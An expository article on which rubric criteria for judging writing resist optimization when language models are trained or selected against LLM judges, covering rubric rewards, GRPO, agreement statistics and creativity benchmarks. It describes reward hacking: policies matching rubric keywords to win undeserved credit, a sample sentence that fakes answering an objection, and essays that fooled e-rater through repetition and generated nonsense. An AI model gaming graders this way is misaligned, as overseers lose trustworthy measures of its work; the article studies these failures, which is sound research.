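# Which kinds of evaluation criteria resist optimization by AI generators

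## What it means for a criterion to resist optimization

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers grade essays with rubrics partly because named criteria help two teachers arrive at the same mark, and partly because they show students where they gained or lost marks. In the last few years, developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have also begun training models to score well on rubrics. This changes what a criterion has to withstand, because a student usually hands in one essay for one grade, while a model in training produces many thousands of drafts. Each round of training makes the model more likely to write whatever scored well in the previous round.

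### Six traits of writing

One familiar rubric for school writing has six broad criteria, called traits. The table condenses the top and bottom of the five-point scale in the Northwest Regional Educational Laboratory's *6+1 Trait® Writing Scoring Continuum*.

| Trait | A paper at level 5 | A paper at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Narrow, clear topic; telling details that go past the obvious | No central theme; the reader has to guess at the meaning |
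| Organization | The order carries the reader along, from an inviting opening to a satisfying end | Events and details in a loose string, with no real lead or conclusion |
| Voice | A particular person speaks to the reader and takes risks | The writer seems indifferent and reveals nothing |
| Word choice | Specific, accurate, natural words, some of them striking | Vague, limited or misused words |
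| Sentence fluency | Varied sentences that read aloud easily | Choppy or rambling sentences, many with the same opening |
| Conventions | Few errors in spelling, punctuation, capitalization, grammar or usage | So many errors that the reader must decode first and read for meaning second |

(The "+1" is an optional seventh trait, presentation, for handwriting and layout.)

Rubrics for language models tend to have narrower criteria, often written separately for each prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, includes a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One of the rubric's ten items requires exactly five artifacts, and another requires "a sense of intrigue and mystery". The first is a checkable criterion because a program or a reader can decide it by applying a stated rule, in this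 case by counting. The second is a taste criterion because two competent graders can disagree about it without either being mistaken. The rubric marks both as hard rules, so a criterion's importance doesn't determine which kind it is.

Conventions are the usual example of a criterion that can be checked, and voice is the usual example of one that depends on taste, but judging conventions can also require taste. At level 5, the Northwest Regional Educational Laboratory's rubric allows a writer to bend conventions for effect if the effect works, and a reader has to use taste to decide whether it does.

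### How a rubric becomes a reward

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the right one and give a reward of 1 or 0. Most writing has no right answer to compare with. According to Lambert, rubrics came into training in late 2024 and 2025 to provide nearly verifiable criteria for prompts without a right answer.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the method that much later work follows. For each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items, working from a reference answer, and labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A second language model then graded the drafts of the model in training. A language model in this role is an LLM judge (some papers call it a verifier). For each criterion the judge gives a binary verdict, 1 if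 the draft meets it and 0 if it does not, and a weighted average turns the verdicts into one number:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the draft, *k* the number of criteria, *c<sub>j</sub>* the verdict on criterion *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* its weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. The mathematics problem is the special case of one criterion with a weight of 1.

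Suppose the prompt is an essay on whether schools should require uniforms, and the rubric has three criteria:

- the essay takes a position in its first paragraph (essential, weight 1.0);
- the essay answers an objection to that position (important, weight 0.7);
- the spelling is correct (optional, weight 0.3).

The weights are the ones Gunjal and colleagues gave those labels. Draft A takes a position and answers an objection but misspells two words. Its reward is (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.0 = 0.85. Draft B takes a position and has perfect spelling but ignores every objection. Its reward is (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65.

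All three are presence criteria, which reward a text for containing something. An absence criterion rewards a text for avoiding a fault. Gunjal and colleagues worded their pitfalls as things done right ("The response avoids misinformation") and could therefore keep the formula as it stands. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that allows negative weights:

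$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

For a fault, the verdict *g<sub>k</sub>* is again 1 when the criterion holds, but the draft earns the absolute value of the weight when the verdict is 0. If the rubric above also included "the essay repeats a point" with a weight of −0.5, Draft A would get (1.7 + 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.88 if it does not repeat a point and 1.7 / 2.5 = 0.68 if it does.

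Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This did somewhat better in their tests, but a single rating doesn't show which criteria it was based on, so it reveals little about how a particular criterion behaves.

Companies already train on criteria of both kinds. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) found signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for four Chinese model families: Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's developers list expressiveness and creativity among their criteria for chat and role-play.

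### Two sources of pressure

A proxy reward is the score that training or selection raises. It stands in for the quality that people want but cannot compute directly. Optimization pressure is how hard a process pushes outputs toward a higher proxy reward, and it comes in two main forms.

The simpler form is best-of-*n* selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a procedure in which the model writes *n* drafts independently, the grader scores each one, and the user gets the draft with the highest score. The model does not change. The pressure grows with *n* and is concentrated on the drafts the grader ranks highest. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1 percent of the model's possible drafts is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 4 percent with 4 drafts and 47 percent with 64. *Whether or Where?*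 (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a grader's average accuracy can be a poor guide to best-of-*n*, because selection with a large *n* rarely picks an average draft. A few bad judgments at the very top of the ranking can decide the result, depending on what kind of errors the grader makes there.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and many of those who train on rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues among them, update it with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, needs a second model of about the same size to estimate how good a draft ought to be. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average of a group. One step goes as follows:

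1. The policy writes a group of drafts for the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
2. The grader scores each draft, giving rewards *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on.
3. Each draft gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation: *A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean) / sd.
4. An update makes the words of drafts with a positive advantage more probable and the words of drafts with a negative advantage less probable. A penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from the model it started as.

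In a group of four drafts, two like Draft A and two like Draft B, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the first two drafts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Every word in a draft gets that draft's advantage, so the update reinforces Draft A's misspellings along with its answer to the objection. Only other groups, in which the better-spelled draft scores higher, can undo this. The updated policy generates the next group, so small preferences of the grader can compound over hundreds of steps, which doesn't happen with best-of-*n* because it doesn't update the policy.

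### Resistance and three ways to lose it

A criterion resists optimization if optimizing for a higher score also improves the quality that the criterion stands for. That quality is what the rubric's author wanted from the criterion, which is usually more than its wording. For example, people who put "the spelling is correct" on a rubric seldom want only correct spelling. They want an essay that a reader can read without stumbling, from a writer with a command of the language, and correct spelling is a sign of that.

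Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as the proxy reward increases. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or fall throughout. They define the second pattern as reward hacking and call the point where quality starts to fall the hacking threshold. A criterion fully resists optimization if true quality rises throughout. If quality rises and then falls, the criterion still resists up to the threshold, which may be enough for someone who stops optimizing in time.

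Whether a criterion resists optimization thus depends on the grader, the policy and the amount of pressure, as well as on the criterion itself. An experiment cannot establish resistance beyond the pressure it applied. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve past the number of drafts tested, because a defect confined to the top thousandth of scores is practically invisible until the number of drafts is near a thousand.

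An experiment also needs a measure of quality other than the score being optimized. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three strong models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which graded the drafts but played no part in the training. Such reference judges are a check on the training grader, but Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the judges' grades are not ground truth.

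Resistance can fail in three ways, and the essay on school uniforms can serve as an example of each.

A criterion reaches **saturation** when nearly every draft earns the top score, so it no longer tells drafts apart. If all sixteen essays in a group have perfect spelling, the spelling criterion adds 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 to each reward and to the group average, so its contribution disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. A draft with a misspelling would still score lower, but the criterion cannot pick out the better of two clean drafts, and any further gain in reward has to come from elsewhere. Whether this is a failure is debatable, since the spelling really is correct. The criterion is enough for someone who wants a minimum standard, but not for someone who wants to measure how good the writing is.

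**Exploitation** occurs when the grader gives credit for a criterion that the text does not meet. Suppose the rubric requires an answer to an objection, and the draft reads, "Critics of uniforms have raised serious concerns, and a careful look at the evidence lays them to rest." That sentence neither states an objection nor answers one, but a hurried judge may give the point anyway because it uses the vocabulary of both. Shan and Shao call this surface pattern matching, where the policy repeats the rubric's keywords without doing the work they describe.

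**Displacement** occurs when a text meets the criterion but gets worse in ways the rubric does not score. A policy can reach perfect spelling by avoiding every word that is hard to spell. The essay then has no spelling errors, but it also lacks words like "conscientious" and "bourgeois", and its word choice is flat. The Northwest Regional Educational Laboratory's school rubric protects against this. At level 5 it requires spelling that is "generally correct, even on more difficult words", and from grade 7 on it requires writing complex enough to show a wide range of conventions. Shortening that to "the spelling is correct", so that a judge can answer yes or no, removes this protection.

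Exploitation and displacement both raise the score without improving the essay. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish them with two comparisons. If stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same drafts and deny credit that the training grader gave, the grader made a mistake, which is exploitation. If strong judges prefer the trained model's drafts when they have the rubric but the untrained model's drafts when they don't, the rubric omits something, which is displacement. A better grader can fix exploitation but not displacement, because in displacement the grader has applied the rubric correctly.

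### Reliability, validity and how to measure agreement

Much of what people believe about which criteria are trustworthy comes from a different kind of evidence, namely how well graders agree. Specialists in testing distinguish reliability from validity. A score is reliable if graders working separately give the same text the same score, and valid if it measures what it should. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

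Studies commonly report three statistics for reliability. One is exact agreement, the share of texts to which two graders give the same score. It is simple to understand but easy to inflate, because graders who give almost every text the same score will agree most of the time, regardless of how they choose their scores.

Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, corrects for that. It compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement that chance would produce if each grader kept the same overall mix of scores but dealt them out at random. It also counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so that a gap of two points weighs four times as much as a gap of one:

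$$\text{QWK}=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

*O<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of texts that got score *i* from the first grader and *j* from the second, and *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the number expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

An invented example shows how far the two can part. Two teachers score 100 well-edited essays for conventions, and nearly all the essays get a 5:

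| | Second teacher gives 4 | Second teacher gives 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher gives 4 | 1 | 4 |
| First teacher gives 5 | 4 | 91 |

The two teachers give the same score to 92 percent of the essays and differ by one point on the other 8. If each handed out five 4s and ninety-five 5s at random, they would disagree on 9.5 essays on average, so QWK is 1 − 8/9.5, or about 0.16. It is this low because the teachers hardly agree on which essays deserve a 4, even though they agree that most deserve a 5.

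Now suppose the same teachers score another 100 essays for ideas, and each teacher gives each score from 1 to 5 to twenty essays. They match on 60 essays and differ by one point on the other 40. Exact agreement drops to 60 percent, but QWK is 0.90 because the total squared disagreement is 40, compared with the 400 expected by chance.

QWK can be low because the graders are confused or because the texts are too similar to rank. A saturated criterion often has a low QWK for the second reason. Checking exact agreement and the spread of scores helps determine which reason applies.

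The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a similar measure based on variance. In its simplest form, it is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than from differences between graders or noise. It works for any number of graders. It has several versions, and some are unaffected by a constant difference in severity between graders, so two published figures are not always comparable. For the two examples above, the ICC is about 0.16 and 0.90, the same as QWK.

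None of these statistics measures validity. If two graders both give higher marks for voice to longer essays, they can reach a QWK near 1 while measuring length, because every measure of agreement counts a shared bias as agreement. Reference judges can also share biases with the grader used in training. On medical and scientific answers, the three judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with human experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, but Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out that the panel and the training grader share some errors.

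Agreement figures also don't show whether a grader's errors are lenient or harsh. When GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, graded answers to science questions, 76% of its verdicts matched the majority of that panel. About 20% gave credit that the panel withheld, and only 4% withheld credit that the panel gave. Both kinds of error are a nuisance when reporting an average grade, but lenient errors are the dangerous ones in training because they reward the policy for answers that don't deserve credit.

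Agreement figures are also limited because most studies of writing assessment use texts by students. Nobody selected those texts, or trained their writers over thousands of attempts, to get the highest score from the particular graders in the study, so the figures show how criteria behave without optimization pressure. Only experiments that apply such pressure can settle whether the figures carry over to an optimized generator.

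### The question and three answers to it

Views differ on which criteria still track quality once developers push a generator to satisfy them. The common view is that checkable criteria such as spelling and grammar do, because a rule settles whether they are met, while voice, style and creativity drift toward whatever the grader likes. A second view is that checkable criteria stop tracking quality first, because a capable model soon meets them in every draft, or meets them to the letter at the expense of everything else. A third view is that the kind of criterion matters less than the grader who applies it. The experimental setup in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is based on this third view, and lets researchers plant a known bias in a judge and watch how it sets off reward hacking during training.

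## The case that checkable criteria hold and matters of taste drift

The common view is based on how much room a criterion leaves for interpretation. "The essay has exactly five paragraphs" leaves almost none. A grader can miscount, but anyone who recounts will catch the mistake, and over thousands of drafts the only dependable way to earn the point is to write five paragraphs. When the criterion is "The essay has a distinctive voice", a draft earns the point by matching its grader's idea of a distinctive voice. A policy trained on those verdicts learns that grader's preferences along with anything more general about good writing.

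### Why room for interpretation should matter

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, advises developers to make a task verifiable whenever they can. A program that runs tests or compares answers returns the same score every time at almost no cost, and flattering language doesn't affect that score. The developer also knows exactly what the reward computes, and therefore what the model is being trained to do. The alternative is a reward model trained on people's preferences, but it only approximates them, and the model being trained can find the places where the approximation is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues credit verifiable rewards with strong gains in mathematics and coding, which supports the book's advice. But a program can check only a small part of most writing rubrics, and *What Broke & Why* concedes that programs mostly can't verify open-ended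 helpfulness.

There is good evidence for the other half of the argument, that taste varies from grader to grader. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists judge research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They favoured ideas resembling their own and valued an idea's probability of being true over its novelty. Social scientists tolerated risk more than life scientists did. A generator trained to please social scientists would pick up different habits from one trained to please life scientists, even if both rubrics used the same criterion, "the idea is promising".

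Automatic measures of creativity also often rank the same texts differently, according to *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025). Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, reflected fluency more than novelty. The creativity index mostly picked up varied vocabulary. LLM judges gave inconsistent verdicts after small changes to their prompts. A policy trained on the creativity index would probably raise its creativity score by learning to use a wider range of words.

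A small model makes the argument more exact. Suppose that a grader's score for a draft is

$$s = q + b$$

where *q* is the part that competent graders share and *b* is this grader's personal leaning. If the leanings of two graders are equally variable and independent of each other and of *q*, the correlation between their scores is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

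which is the intraclass correlation in its simplest form. If *q* and *b* are also normally distributed, drafts that score one point above average are on average only *ρ* points above average in *q*. Say that *ρ* is 0.9 for spelling and 0.3 for voice. Selecting drafts that score a point higher for spelling then gains 0.9 points of shared quality, while selecting drafts that score a point higher for voice gains 0.3, and the remaining 0.7 is the grader's leaning.

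This is probably the best reason to expect that agreement between graders predicts which criteria resist optimization, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The model counts any bias that both graders share as part of quality, *q*. It also describes selection among drafts that a generator already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can produce kinds of draft that nobody has graded. Finally, shared quality always rises in this model, though more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the grader's leaning has to conflict with it among the highest-scoring drafts.

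### The Human Creativity Benchmark

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether experts agree on verifiable criteria and differ on taste. They work at Contra, a network of independent professional creatives, and recruited 28 evaluators in 13 countries from it. Contra has a commercial interest in the subject because Contra Labs offers *Creative Human Data*, a service that uses professionals' judgments to evaluate and fine-tune AI models.

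The evaluators judged what AI models produced for 93 prompts in five domains: landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The prompts followed three stages of a design job. Ideation looks for a direction, mockup develops the chosen direction, and refinement makes targeted edits to nearly finished work. Four models competed on each prompt, with their names hidden. An evaluator first saw the four outputs in all six possible pairs, chose the better one each time and explained the choices. The evaluator then rated every output from 1 to 5 on three dimensions:

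- prompt adherence, or how faithful the output is to the prompt;
- usability, or how well it would work in a professional setting;
- visual appeal, or how interesting, cohesive and polished it looks.

The study collected 5,940 pairwise choices, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written responses. Hopkins and colleagues expected agreement to be highest on prompt adherence, because its criteria are checkable, lower on usability, and lowest on visual appeal.

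They report that agreement on prompt adherence was consistently higher than agreement on visual appeal, but they give no coefficient for each dimension, so the size of the difference is unclear. Evaluators also agreed closely about obvious faults such as illegible text. Their written responses fit this pattern. They cited unreadable text and mismatches with the prompt as failures, and turned to taste once the outputs were competent.

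The study reports agreement at each stage as Kendall's *W*, which measures how similarly several people rank the same items. *W* is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Each domain had five evaluators, so random rankings would still give a *W* of 0.2 on average.

| Domain | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

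Evaluators agreed more about advertising images as the job went on, which Hopkins and colleagues attribute to feedback narrowing toward more verifiable matters. Typography, for example, rose from 3 percent of mentions at ideation to about 34 percent at refinement. For landing pages, agreement fell. One output was a clear favourite at ideation, but by refinement all four models produced pages that worked, with average ratings between 3.9 and 4.4. Evaluators increasingly explained their rankings by personal preference.

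So agreement depends on the outputs as well as the criterion. Experts agree more when some outputs have visible faults than when none do. This partly supports the common view, because training removes visible faults. As a generator improves, more of any further gain in preference has to come from matters on which experts differ.

Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern "is not a clean partition of objective and subjective criteria". The dimensions do measure different things. At the refinement stage for advertising images, two models had similar averages for prompt adherence (4.00 for Seedream 4.5 and 4.03 for Gemini 3 Image) but very different ones for visual appeal (3.90 and 2.97). Yet usability and visual appeal had a correlation of 0.818 at refinement, which suggests either that good-looking designs tend to be usable or that evaluators who liked an output scored it higher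 on everything. Prompt adherence is also only partly checkable. A reader can check whether a requested headline is there, but rating how "faithful" an image is from 1 to 5 takes judgment.

Overall agreement was low, too. The study reports Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, for each model in each domain and stage. Only 4 of the 60 values exceed 0.5, and 12 are below zero. Some may be low because a single model's outputs resemble one another, which lowers alpha as it does QWK. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few evaluators for strong statistical claims and did not sample each prompt repeatedly.

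The benchmark has two larger gaps as evidence about optimization. It covers design, images and video but not essays, so applying it to voice or word choice is an analogy. Also, nobody trained a model against the ratings. The study shows where experts differed about the output of existing models, and we can only infer what a model trained on the ratings would do with those differences.

### Disagreement that isn't error

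If two teachers disagree about whether "accommodate" has two *m*'s, one of them is wrong, and a dictionary will show which. Many methods for combining graders' verdicts assume that every disagreement has a right answer like this. Dawid–Skene modelling, for instance, estimates how often each grader errs to recover the true answer. Hopkins and colleagues argue that in creative work there may be no true answer to recover. One evaluator in their study called an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. The image's scores for visual appeal ran from 1 to 4. An average would place it near the middle of the scale and hide the fact that some clients would want it and others would reject it.

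They conclude that models should be consistent where experts agree and steerable where experts differ. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, define steerability as whether a user with a specific goal can get an output that satisfies it. They distinguish this from the quality and breadth of what a model can produce, because a model that can write in fifty voices is of little use to someone who can't get the voice they want.

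A reward built from averaged taste works against steerability, and GRPO makes this worse. Suppose three of five graders prefer ornate essays to plain ones, and each essay's reward is the share of graders who prefer its style. Ornate essays then get 0.6 and plain ones 0.4. In a group with two of each, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the ornate essays get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1. If all five graders preferred ornate, the rewards would be 1 and 0 and the standard deviation 0.5, but the advantages would be the same. When nothing else separates the drafts, a bare majority therefore pushes the policy as hard as a unanimous panel does. Adding graders protects against one person's quirks, but the policy still ends up with a single style.

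The argument can be taken too far, because some disagreement about taste is ordinary error, such as when an evaluator is tired or misreads the prompt. Asking the same people to rate the same images again a week later would help distinguish error from real preferences, which should mostly stay the same, but the benchmark doesn't include this step.

Taste is also partly shared. At the ideation stage for landing pages, Claude Opus 4.6 won 80 percent of its comparisons, which would be very unlikely if preferences were purely personal. In Contra Labs and BenchFlow's *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), which uses newer models and real client briefs, the top system won 90 percent of blind votes and ranked above the human reference designs. Such votes reflect usability as well as looks, so they overstate the agreement on taste alone. But Evans found that a fairly small model trained on the scientists'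 ratings beat the strongest general models at predicting those ratings by up to 27 percent, and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. A grader therefore appears able to learn the shared part of a group's taste, but this doesn't establish whether that part survives when a policy optimizes against the grader.

Current models appear to roughly fit the common view. *Design Creativity Bench* (Dey, 2026) compared interface designs by models and by people. Every model met more than 90 percent of the acceptance criteria in its briefs, and the best met 99.2 percent, slightly more than the human designers' 98.0 percent. But the models' designs were much more alike. Designs by two models given the same prompt scored 0.592 on a measure of distinctiveness, compared with 0.764 for designs by a model and a person. When the same design goal moved to a different kind of product, human designs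 changed far more than the models' did (0.902 against 0.581). *CreativeBench*, which tests creativity in writing code, similarly found that larger models are more correct but less divergent.

Neither benchmark isolates the effect of training on a rubric, so the sameness may have other causes, such as the text and designs the models learned from. A criterion that every model meets more than 90 percent of the time could be holding up well or could have become too easy.

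### What the view predicts

Room for interpretation explains exploitation better than it explains displacement. A checkable criterion closes the gap between the score and the criterion's wording, but not the gap between the wording and the quality behind it. The common view therefore needs a further assumption, that correct spelling remains a sign of good writing even after a policy has trained on it. With that assumption added, the view makes predictions that evidence could contradict:

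1. Graders should agree more on conventions than on ideas or voice, even in student essays that nobody has optimized.
2. As a policy trains on a rubric, the training grader and the reference judges should stay close together on checkable criteria and move apart on taste criteria. Most exploitation should occur in the taste criteria, and the criteria that a program checks should hold up best.
3. If two policies train on the same rubric under different graders, their spelling should end up much the same and their voices should differ. This is the most distinctive of the predictions, because training that merely made all writing blander would leave the two voices alike.
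4. When the score on a checkable criterion rises, the rest of the text should not get worse. Displacement would count against the view, even if every verdict on the criterion were correct.

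## The case that checkable criteria lose their meaning first

A rule clear enough to settle whether an essay meets a criterion is usually clear enough for a generator to follow. Once a generator follows the rule in every draft, the criterion is saturated. Good and bad essays both earn its points, so it no longer separates them, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

### Correct spelling as a sign of something else

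Ellis Page, who developed the first automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished what a grader cares about from what a computer can count. He called the intrinsic quality a "trin" and its approximation a "prox," as Perelman (2020) recalls in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*. Good diction was one trin, and its prox was the share of an essay's words that don't appear on a list of common ones. Perelman, a retired director of writing programs at MIT, compares a prox to a large home library, which suggests that its owner is well read but may have been bought by the foot by an interior decorator.

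Correct spelling is also a proxy for good argument. It works in student essays because students who read and practise a lot tend to both spell and argue better. Hao (2026), a research director at the Educational Testing Service (which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools), argues in *AI-assisted Writing* that generative AI weakens this link. Accurate grammar and clear organization often used to accompany strong reasoning, but writers can now get both from AI with minimal effort, however weak their reasoning. The National Council of Teachers of English in the United States (NCTE, 2013) made a similar objection to machine scoring almost a decade before ChatGPT appeared, pointing out that errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation are the easiest to fix when a writer has time to revise.

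A yes-or-no criterion gradually stops distinguishing drafts as more of them meet it. If a share *p* of drafts passes, the variance of the verdicts is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half pass and about 0.01 when 99 percent do. Suppose GRPO samples groups of 16 independent drafts. At a 99 percent pass rate, all 16 pass in 0.99<sup>16</sup>, or 85 percent, of the groups, and in those groups the criterion has no effect on the update. A taste criterion that half the drafts meet would separate drafts in practically every group, although it might do so by the grader's whims.

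### Thirty Korean essays

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examined which rubric criteria produced the essays' total scores. They reanalysed the scores of 30 argumentative essays in Korean. Students wrote six of them, and GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 wrote six each. Each prompt to the models specified an elementary-, middle- or high-school writing level. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay out of 100 on 16 criteria, with 40 points for content, 10 for organization and 50 for expression.

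The LLM essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44, a gap of 18.35. All three readers gave every model a higher average than the students. If each LLM essay is paired with each student essay, the LLM essay has the higher total in 136 of the 144 pairs. Because the total is a sum, the gap is also the sum of 16 smaller gaps, one for each criterion (the differences below come from unrounded averages):

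| Criterion (maximum) | Students | LLMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthography: spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register that suits the genre (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph structure (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction (10) | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Seven other criteria on which LLMs led (35) | 21.8 | 30.3 | +8.5 |
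| No needless repetition of words (5) | 4.22 | 4.17 | −0.06 |
| Creative wording (10) | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Orthography and register account for 8.19 points, or 44.7 percent, of the gap. An essay earned all 10 points for orthography if it had fewer than one error per 100 words. Three readers each rated the 24 LLM essays, giving full marks for orthography in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. Of the five sources, the students had the highest average on creative content and on natural phrasing, where sentences that sounded translated lost points. They tied with Qwen2 for the highest average on creative wording.

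The two totals don't show any of this. The students lead by 3.06 points in creative content, but the LLMs' 3.47-point lead in register alone more than cancels that. Orthography and register account for 14.86 of the average LLM essay's 71.79 points, about a fifth, and nearly every LLM essay gets those points. A teacher who used the rubric to pick the best of the 24 LLM essays would get no help from orthography and very little from register.

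The total also gives a flattering impression of how well the readers agreed. Park and Han report intraclass correlations both for a single reader and for the average of all three:

| Score | One reader | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Total | .605 | .821 |
| Creative content | .185 | .405 |
| Creative wording | .158 | .361 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | .091 | .231 |

A figure of .821 is little evidence about the three criteria below it, whose confidence intervals all include zero, even though it would reassure most users of a rubric. Park and Han give no separate coefficient for orthography, although the readers agreed perfectly on it for the LLM essays.

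The low agreement between readers also weakens the evidence for the students' lead. On natural phrasing, one reader gave all four models higher averages than the students, while another gave the students 4.17 out of 5 and no model more than 0.83. On creative content, two readers favoured the students and the third favoured Qwen2. The study is therefore good evidence that the formal criteria had stopped separating LLM essays, but only weak evidence that the taste criteria were separating them correctly.

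The LLM essays also led on criteria other than form. Without orthography and register, they would still average about 57 points out of 85, compared with 47 for the students, because the readers also gave them more credit for evidence, counterarguments and organization. Weighting all 16 criteria equally widens the gap to about 21 points. But the breakdown changes how to interpret the original gap, since nearly half of it comes from orthography and register, on which the models had almost no room left to improve.

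The gap between student and LLM scores also depends on school level. Student totals rise from 42.50 in elementary school to 64.00 in high school, while the LLM averages are 67.25 in elementary school, 75.50 in middle school and 72.63 in high school. The gap therefore shrinks from 24.75 points to 8.63. A model that imitated an elementary pupil well would presumably have misspelled a few words and lost points. But with only two student essays at each level, a single unusual pupil could change the pattern.

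That small sample is the study's most obvious weakness, but the readers are also a problem. In an earlier phase, they had guessed which of 30 other essays came from LLMs, learned the answers, discussed the recurring features and then helped write the rubric. When they scored this study's essays, they did not see the sources but recorded a guess for each one. A reader who suspects that an LLM wrote an essay may expect good spelling and dull ideas, so we cannot tell how much the scores reflect such expectations rather than the quality of the text. Nobody has validated the rubric either, and its designers gave expression half of the points, compared with 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework they adapted.

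The study's most important limit on the question of optimization is that nobody trained these models on this rubric. They wrote to a prompt, so the study cannot show how optimization would have affected creativity or phrasing. On orthography, though, the absence of training arguably strengthens the opposing view. These models are old by the standards of 2026, and they already scored at the ceiling before anyone began to optimize for it.

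### Writing for e-rater

Older evidence, about writers who do aim at a score, comes from e-rater, a program ETS has used to score essays since 1999. E-rater computes a weighted sum of an essay's numerical features. ETS chose the weights so that the sums would match the scores people had given to a large set of student essays. One version counted grammatical and mechanical errors, measured organization by the number of sections in the argument and development by their average length, and used average word length as a sign of sophisticated vocabulary. A program can check all of these features, but several stand in for qualities that no program of the time could judge.

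ETS ran an early test of whether writers could fool its own scoring program, e-rater. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) invited writing experts to trick the program into scoring essays too high or too low, and explained how it worked, including the cue words it looked for. Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays, which two trained readers also scored. Inflating a score was evidently easier than lowering one. The writers were right about 26 of the 30 essays they expected e-rater to overrate, but only 10 of the 24 they expected it to underrate.

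Repeating the same paragraphs several times produced the largest discrepancies between e-rater and the human readers. Rewording the first sentence of each copy and changing a few key words also worked. Other writers rambled or used faulty logic while including plenty of relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. The two human readers came within a point of each other on 92 percent of the essays, but e-rater came within a point of a reader on only about 65 percent.

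Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might give inaccurate scores if a high-stakes test relied on it alone. ETS responded with flags for specific tricks. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a short account of the same study, says that later versions detect this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters without an e-rater score. On the GRE, a trained person scores every essay anyway, and a second person scores it when the first and e-rater disagree.

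Defenders of automated scoring also argued that experts could fool the machines but students couldn't. *BABEL Generator* describes how Perelman and three undergraduates tested that claim in 2014 with a program less intelligent than any student. Their Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. They took most of its design from *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006), in which Attali and Burstein, two of e-rater's developers, explain the features it scores. After four weekly meetings, they had essays that received high scores from all four scoring engines they could access.

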